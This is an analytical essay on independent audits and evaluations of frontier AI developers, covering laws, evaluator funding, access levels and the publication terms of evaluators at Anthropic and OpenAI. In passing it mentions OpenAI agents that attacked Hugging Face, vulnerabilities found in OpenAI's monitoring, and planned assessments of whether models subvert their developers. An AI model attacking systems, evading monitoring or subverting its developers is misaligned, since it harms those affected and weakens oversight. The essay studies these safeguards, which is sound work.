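| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must undergo an annual audit | 1 January 2028 | A failure to comply is evidence of a violation |
| Connecticut pilot | None for companies, since taking part is voluntary | Passed in May 2026 | A favourable result can support the company in a civil case |
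| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large developers would undergo assessment every six months | Introduced in July 2026, still a bill in October | A licensed IVO would report whether the developer was mitigating catastrophic risks |
| EU code of practice | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Published in July 2025 | The AI Office can use its powers under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Companies pledge to work with an auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026 | None in law |

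Polls suggest that the public likes the idea of verification. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University survey in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed AI development. They also cite a finding that 67% had a positive impression of IVOs, but that figure comes from Fathom, which sponsored California's bill. People who support independent standards may have no view on whether an IVO, a ministry or a court should enforce them.

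### Can an adviser become an auditor?

The new laws may force some AI safety organisations to choose between roles. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from auditing anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. GovAI's feedback on developers' safety policies would probably not count as material design if it were only a few comments on a draft. But an organisation that wrote much of a developer's policy could not later carry out a covered audit of that policy in California.

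METR's case is easier to decide, although METR prototyped the kind of safety policy that many developers now have. The ban applies to work done for the company under audit, so publishing an idea that others copy should not disqualify METR.

People who helped to write a policy or design a safeguard should not audit it, because they have an obvious reason to conclude that it works. They often understand its weaknesses best, but they can explain those weaknesses to the auditor.

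Many evaluations will remain outside these laws. Measuring the length of tasks a model can complete does not involve examining a company's internal controls, so it would probably not count as a covered audit. METR could continue to publish such measurements without registering, and would have to decide whether to register only if it also wanted to check compliance with state law.

### Frontier models or systems in use

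Kalkar and colleagues object that most plans for IVOs concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks, and neglect the harm that AI systems do in ordinary use. Their example is a draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Software that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall far short of this threshold.

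The objection concerns who uses the evidence as well as the kinds of harm. In one cited survey, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A hospital or an employer needs to know how a system works with its own staff, data and customers, which it can't learn from a report on whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

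Kalkar and colleagues would decide whether a system needs verification by how it is used. If the same model drafted emails and screened job applicants, only the screening might need an IVO. A favourable finding would apply to one version of the system in one setting. If the developer updated the model or the employer used it for something else, somebody would have to review the finding. This is more precise than certifying a model in general, though it would require many more assessments.

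The criticism best fits Illinois's law and the two federal proposals, which concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risk. But the final text of California's SB 813 covers any AI system or model and does not restrict IVOs to catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot assesses systems against the state's own standards of risk and harm, which is close to what Kalkar and colleagues want.

One argument for auditing frontier models first is that improving a model can benefit every product built on it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company using a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. The newest abilities are also the least understood, and audits of hospitals and employers would never find problems in a model that only the developer's staff use. Brundage and colleagues accept that particular uses also need their own assessments.

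A case from Michigan supports both sides. The state's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about the algorithmic system it used. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete data on time, which delayed later audits. The case shows that a system can need scrutiny long after its developer has sold it, and that auditors of systems in use may make no progress without the developer's help.

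Illinois reasonably began with frontier developers, because a catastrophe may be impossible to reverse and few other laws deal with it. Employers and hospitals already answer to regulators in many of the areas where AI could cause harm. A shortage of evaluators is a weaker reason for delay, because auditing hiring software requires people who understand employment and discrimination, and most of them would not otherwise be testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

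Kalkar and colleagues suggest requiring developers to share information about their models with IVOs that assess deployed systems, under rules that protect trade secrets. This duty would help with both kinds of audit. An impartial authority would make binding decisions on disputes over access. An IVO that still lacked the evidence it needed could report that it could not reach a conclusion, so a company could not obtain a favourable finding by withholding information.

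## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who controls access

A legal duty to share information would free evaluators from only one kind of dependence on developers. An independent evaluator can choose its questions and methods, reach its own conclusions and keep working without the approval of the company it assesses. An evaluator may have some of these freedoms but not others, so it helps to ask separately who pays, who selects the evaluator, who chooses the method, who controls access to models and computing power, and whether the work can continue.

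The UK AI Security Institute's large public budget does not guarantee it long access to models. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, whereas Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees in total. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that both organisations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

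### Degrees of access

An evaluator needs access to the model, information about it and time to use both. Charnock and colleagues grade each of these separately.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, an evaluator can examine everything inside the model and train it further.

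The difference affects what an evaluator can find. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer 1% of the time, an evaluator with black-box access who tries a hundred times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is even if the model never produces it during testing.

Information about the training data, the safeguards and the company's own tests helps evaluators find blind spots. Extra time lets them repair faulty tests and run them again. Their time with a model before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

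| Access level | Model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

These levels describe only what the evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues also depend on how the auditors use their access.

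The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 on their scale of access levels matches the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 matches "the state of the art" and AL3 matches "more innovative". If they are right, a company could give evaluators only AL1, the least access on the scale, and still claim to follow best practice.

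Deeper access creates risks for developers. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works with several companies might unintentionally pass one company's knowledge to another. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, could probably deal with these risks. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks because companies already admit evaluators voluntarily. This doesn't follow, since companies have volunteered only for the access they give now and may refuse more because they expect the drawbacks to be too great.

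The European Commission may be able to require access from AI developers instead of relying on their goodwill. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would let it use model weights, the infrastructure that hosts a model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The institute campaigns for strict rules, but its account of the draft is specific.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private from developers. If they test a model through the company's service, the company can read the questions. It could then train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores nearly meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without mutual privacy, an evaluator's independence and results are both difficult to trust.

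MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one attempt to solve this problem. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing Google's secrets. The method used hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process.

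### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

AVERI, METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio were among the eight founders of the AI Evaluator Forum, which began in December 2025. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) groups these conditions under access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods.

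The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the property being evaluated. At a minimum this means open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues complain that the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, since a test of chemistry knowledge needs less access than a search for hidden deception. But a developer can exploit the vagueness by arguing that whatever access it has offered is sufficient.

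The evaluator needs enough computing power to repeat its tests and explore surprising results, and enough time to be thorough. An evaluator with full control of its method may still be unable to carry it out if it has only a few days and a strict limit on queries.

Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, has published rules under which, for example, it chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. The rules let developers read the reports in advance and identify confidential business information for removal, but give them no say over the conclusions.

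SecureBio states which tests it ran and the software, tools and settings it used, so readers can judge the results. It also discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also has a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own equity in it. The rule is clear and easy to check, and it matters because AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares and many evaluators used to work for them. It would not cover a donor with a stake in the company. Donors do not analyse the results, but one who supplies much of an evaluator's income could influence which subjects the evaluator studies.

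Kalkar and colleagues would add a ban on selling advice or repairs to a company under evaluation, as American law does for some services sold by financial auditors. Under such a ban, Apollo could not sell its Watcher product to a developer to fix faults Apollo had found there. Brundage and colleagues also want to require disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. A waiting period would make hiring harder at present, because only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing frontier AI safety.

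METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its staff contributed to AEF-1, so evaluators helped to write their own standard. Adan and colleagues warn that standards like this come mainly from organisations that already have the resources to meet them. Still, a small evaluator can cite the standard when a developer offers it, for example, only three days and a list of approved questions.

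### Who controls the infrastructure

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an organisation could meet every condition this year and have no access next year. Adan and colleagues created the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) to examine whether evaluators can keep working on their own terms.

Power over an evaluation consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the tests require. Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, such as time limits and renewal. An evaluation is adequate if it is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to evaluate, publish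 the findings, repeat the tests and look for serious faults without risking their future access.

Adan and colleagues applied PAAI to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Who controlled what | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design ("extractive collaboration") | Kenya's part in two joint tests, a medical study by Georgia Tech and Google, a Barcelona ultrasound study | None or minimal in the joint tests, not assessed in the others |
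| Africans controlled the design only ("dependent innovation") | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench, two reviews that ran no models | Partial |
| Africans controlled the design and at least some infrastructure ("constrained independence") | Lelapa, Sunbird, SAfriSenti | Partial for Lelapa, high for the others |

In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. The African sites lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to run the evaluation. A shortage of powerful computers cannot explain the division of work, because the model ran on a single consumer graphics card.

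The Uhura project had a different weakness, because it depended on a company whose models it was testing. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two existing tests into six African languages and used them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Masakhane published the results independently, but OpenAI provided free credits for its service, and several of the project's co-authors worked for OpenAI.

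SAfriSenti, a South African study of the sentiments expressed in tweets, shows that research can be independent without costing much. The researchers had no outside funding. They used university computers and paid cloud services, and volunteers labelled the data. The project was limited mainly by how much the volunteers could do.

Adan and colleagues conclude that control of the design alone never led to more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

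The coding also seems inconsistent. Their rule treats free credits from a provider as partial infrastructure authority, and they apply it to Lelapa, which used free Microsoft credits. But they code the infrastructure of Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as external, although these projects also relied on credits or short-term grants. They may have treated Lelapa differently because it was testing a model it owned. If they had applied the rule as written, all three projects would have joined Lelapa's group. Only the two reviews that ran no models would then be examples of control over design alone, which is too few to support the conclusion.

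### Do grants belong to the evaluator?

Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period. They therefore rate the independence of Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation that studied speech recognition, as "high", even though a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for its computing.

This choice has some merit, because money from a funder with no stake in the result is less likely to bias it. The Hewlett Foundation had no obvious commercial interest in how well a speech model handled Kinyarwanda, whereas OpenAI had an interest in how its models did on Uhura.

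But grants run out, as credits do. Adan and colleagues include continuity in their definition of independence, and they say that Sunbird's work depends on the renewal of its grant. The evaluator controls a grant during the current project, but the funder decides whether there is another. On this view, Sunbird's independence would be high for one study and uncertain afterwards.

The same correction would apply to METR and GovAI, which rely on donations. The correction matters more when a few donors dominate a field. GovAI can replace a lost grant if many other foundations care about AI policy, but it will struggle if most of them follow the lead of Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Concentrated funding also makes agreement between organisations less informative. If the same donor supports the people who measure a risk and the people who advise ministers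 about it, ministers have fewer independent opinions than it seems.

### Kenya and the joint tests

Because projects from one continent might show only the effects of poverty, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of state institutes, whose members are mostly from rich countries. The network ran a pilot in November 2024, a test covering several languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025.

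The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises without leading either, and Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises.

In February 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. By July Kenya's institute had a larger role in the design and built ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran these tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments.

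Kenya had therefore gained influence over the content of the tests, but the reports do not show that it could have repeated them alone. It may have preferred to specialise. Canada had a similar role, which suggests that national income does not fully explain Kenya's.

The multilingual test used two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so their developers could not have kept Kenya out. In this case one evaluator depended on another, a relationship that discussions of independence from developers tend to leave out.

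Adan and colleagues also point out that in July the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member and Kenya did not control the scoring, so the people best able to spot these errors had the least power to correct them. The February results fit this pattern less well, because the scorer did worst on Japanese, disagreeing with human reviewers 18.9% of the time, and Japan helped lead that exercise.

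### Three arrangements compared

Control is divided differently in METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, Accenture's work with Anthropic and the British institute's model tests.

| | METR's incident investigation | Accenture's evaluation practice | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Anthropic | The British government |
| Who selects the evaluator? | METR and OpenAI must both agree | Anthropic | The institute and the developer must both agree |
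| Who chooses the method? | METR, within the access it has | Depends on the contract | The institute, within the access it has |
| Who controls access? | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer |
| What does continuity depend on? | Donations and OpenAI's cooperation | The business relationship | Public budgets and developers' cooperation |

METR takes no fee for such work, but OpenAI and other companies give it free use of their models, which its donors would otherwise have to pay for. This is still a form of support, but it is less worrying than a fee because METR's staff can use it only to test the models.

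Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to create a full-service evaluation practice, and they cite this as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own assessment. Accenture is a second party under the definitions in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which calls contracted evaluators "second-party" and reserves "third party" for outsiders who are not under contract.

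A firm of Accenture's size could lose Anthropic's fees and survive, whereas a small nonprofit evaluator whose reputation rests on access to frontier models might not recover from losing that access. But a consultancy that wants to help its clients adopt AI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make it. An unfavourable report could damage Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic as well as a single contract.

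The British institute is the best protected from commercial pressure, and it uses its own method. Its weak point is access. It had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. On the available evidence, Accenture is the least independent of the three, because one company pays it, selected it and controls what it can examine. METR and the institute are hard to rank against each other, because METR does not answer to ministers but the institute has steadier funding.

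A good contract can protect an evaluator during an assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access to systems, information and staff before the work begins, so that a developer cannot restrict access when the evaluator starts investigating something worrying. It also warns that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. These protections end with the contract, and the developer can decline to sign another.

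### Other ways to pay

When a company can choose and pay its own evaluator, evaluators have a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings.

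AI developers are in an even stronger position than those banks were. A bank generally needed a rating from somebody because investors expected one, whereas an American developer that dislikes its evaluator can usually do without an evaluator until compulsory audits begin in Illinois in 2028.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pool into which developers would pay fees on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the pool. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and no funder could veto that work.

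The precedents cited for this plan support some parts of it better than others. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of new medicines, but government officials, not private firms, do the reviewing. The closest match is in Britain, where the financial regulator can appoint a "skilled person" to examine a firm and make the firm pay. But that system works case by case, and the firm sometimes makes the appointment. A fund that assigned private evaluators to every large developer would be more of an experiment than the precedents suggest.

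A voluntary pool would be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would launch. Evaluators would no longer depend on a single paying client, but the Forum belongs to the developers, so they could still influence the fund together or stop contributing.

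Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of posts, shows that a voluntary arrangement can give board members considerable security in the short term. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and Meta cannot end a contract by itself. In the long term, however, the board depends on Meta to top up the trust.

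Industry money can also support research if the funders do not judge the results. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with funds from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. An AI policy institute that took money from developers could copy this structure. Public funding would be especially useful because developers could not cut it off.

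Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers might pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This incentive is good for ordinary losses but weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit or at its own bankruptcy, and other people bear the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model and say that evidence on the alternatives is limited.

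All these schemes change who pays, and some also change who selects the evaluator. None would give evaluators access to a model unless a law or contract provided for it.

### Do evaluators lend developers credibility?

Some critics go further and argue that evaluators help the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Developers benefit when people believe their claims about safety.
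2. An assessment by a respected outsider makes people more likely to believe those claims.
3. Most people cannot tell whether the assessment was thorough.
4. The developer largely decides whether an assessment happens and on what terms.
5. So outside assessments will tend to make people trust developers more than the evidence justifies.

Developers would probably agree that they benefit from outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says these may help to "build confidence in safety claims", and Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give wider access partly because, they argue, it increases trust. This is fine if the trust is deserved, just as investors are usually right to trust audited accounts more than unaudited ones.

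*Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the type of access they had. Without this context, readers cannot judge how much weight to give an assessment. For example, they cannot tell whether the evaluators spent three days making black-box queries or a month inside the company.

Evaluators can reply that this is a reporting fault they can correct, as METR did when it refused to let people describe its early work on GPT-4 as an audit. Standards such as AEF-1 should also help. The reply is convincing for specialists, who read the section on limitations, but less so for everyone else, because a company can announce that outsiders tested its model and leave the limitations in an appendix.

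The developer's control over access further weakens evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. Evaluators with access do sometimes publish unfavourable findings. METR and Redwood published an investigation of a serious failure at OpenAI, and METR staff reported new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. But these cases don't show how often evaluators soften their conclusions, since a softened report is hard to tell from any other. The Hugging Face attack was also public before the investigation appeared, so OpenAI had less to gain from keeping METR out.

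Some critics add that evaluators reduce the pressure for regulation, which assumes that governments would have acted sooner or more strictly without them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Illinois and California passed laws on outside assessment while voluntary testing was expanding, and such laws would be difficult to carry out if nobody had learned to do the assessments. At the federal level, the White House Accord endorsed voluntary arrangements, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that this will devalue independent verification.

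The argument is a good reason to distrust an assessment whose terms are secret, but not for evaluators to stop doing assessments. If METR alone refused to work with OpenAI, the public would lose METR's findings and OpenAI could ask another evaluator. Developers would find it harder to ignore a joint refusal by the members of the AI Evaluator Forum to work under conditions that fall short of AEF-1, because the Forum includes several of the best-known evaluators. The joint refusal would fail if developers could get the same credibility from a consultancy that accepted worse terms.

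## Openness: what evaluators may publish and who decides

Even an evaluator with good terms has to agree with the developer on what it can publish. Openness is how much outsiders can see of an organisation's funding, methods, findings and omissions. An organisation can be open about some of these and closed about others, so we learn very little from hearing an evaluator called "transparent".

Openness about funding lets readers look for conflicts of interest. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Openness about methods means explaining the tests in enough detail for others to judge or repeat them, though publishing the questions would let developers train on them. Openness about findings means publishing results and conclusions, including those that embarrass the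 developer.

Omissions are the easiest to overlook. They include redacted passages, questions the evaluator could not answer, staff it could not interview and assessments it did not complete. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's assessments of new models. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. This entry is useful because, if Apollo had left the model off the list, readers might have assumed that it had never examined the model or had found nothing worth reporting.

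Openness is also different from independence. Anthropic says publicly that it pays Accenture for its evaluation work, but the payment leaves Accenture dependent on the company it assesses. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. Neither belonged to OpenAI, and METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but the public saw very little of what they wrote.

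### The summer pilot at OpenAI

Developers have often published outsiders' findings in their own documents. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, "where possible and relevant". The company being assessed therefore decided what went into the main public record, although evaluators such as METR also published their own reports.

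The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found and reported several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it uses, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

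OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR has said OpenAI did redact some of the findings. Readers cannot tell how much the missing findings matter.

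According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators say they never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. They wanted to try out deep access and said they expected more transparency next time. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but the pilot was much more useful to OpenAI's engineers than to anyone who wanted to know whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

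*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mainly by researchers at GovAI, distinguishes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, an announcement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The paper counts METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer and the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack as the second. It does not count the monitoring pilot, which had ended before the September pledges that the paper discusses. Its writers follow the subject closely, so they had probably not heard of the pilot or could not mention it. The pilot therefore seems to have been at the lowest level of disclosure, with nothing published, for about ten weeks after it ended.

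The paper recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. Each report should cover the scope of the assessment, the findings, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet dealt with. The developer would read each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The summer pilot fell well short of these recommendations.

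To reassure developers who worry about their reputations, the paper suggests that exit clauses could let them withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluator publishes the findings. This option would undo much of the good in these recommendations, because a developer could take part in several evaluations and withdraw from the ones that went badly. Each published report might be accurate, but together they would make the company look safer than it was. An exit clause would be tolerable only if the evaluator could announce that the developer had used it.

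### The October dispute over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said this was still the companies' position on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

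Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

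These replies contradict the story less than they appear to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, namely newcomers, who have the least reputation to protect them in an argument. OpenAI's position leaves open who decides what counts as confidential. A company that can remove whatever it considers confidential can have a good deal of control over a report without approving its text. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. In the summer pilot, evaluators had no independent right to disclose redactions, so OpenAI's "standard practice" was either new or had exceptions.

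Evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The companies' main worry was that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule had applied to whole organisations and not just individuals, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations could take its place.

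### METR's terms at Anthropic

The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October was much closer to what Amodei had promised. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. CNA reports that Anthropic may ask for redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of a model's internal design.

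METR may also describe the kind of material Anthropic has removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The Wall Street Journal reports that some subjects are excluded, including model architectures, which Anthropic thinks carry a high risk of leaking.

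These are the best publication terms that any frontier developer has announced, but redactions can still be large when the permitted categories are narrow, as METR's October assessment showed. The public knows how much Anthropic removed because METR was free to disclose it. Under the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR would have needed the company's agreement to disclose the extent of redactions.

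METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News describes a system of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. This is compatible with SecureBio's rule that developers have no say over its conclusions only because a company may be able to block a report even if it cannot change it.

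Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss its inspector.

### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November differ a good deal from one another. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

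- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

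The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

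METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing what it will cover.

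Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because one of the main reasons to embed evaluators is to examine models that the public cannot see. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work for OpenAI's researchers looks a lot like contract work, as Mowshowitz says.

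The table compares the terms the companies and evaluators have announced. For METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, the entries on redaction and omissions mostly reflect OpenAI's general practice.

| Arrangement | Access | Staff interviews | Redaction | Right to report omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July to August) | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary | No independent right to disclose redactions |
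| METR at Anthropic (from October) | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information, except on subjects such as model architecture | Limited categories, no prior approval | METR may describe redactions and say whether it agrees with them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records | Staff chosen by OpenAI, others only if OpenAI is involved | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may report the effect of redactions, refused attestations and questions it could not assess |
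| METR at OpenAI (from November) | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one training run | As the assessment requires | Confidential information | METR may say whether OpenAI made major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Confidential information, and all results on internal-only models | Transluce may say whether OpenAI made major redactions |
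| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | As the assessment requires | Confidential information | Goodfire may say whether OpenAI made major redactions |

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale points out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She says interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. These options are useful, but evaluators have to know whom to ask for, and employees' messages to each other are one of the best ways to find out.

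Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors will investigate. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but the terms it quotes support the criticism. They allow OpenAI to withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or "IP protection", a term that a frontier developer could apply to almost anything valuable inside the company.

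### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to staff matter more because OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang that autumn. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

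The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team suspected the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything, and METR has since hired him.

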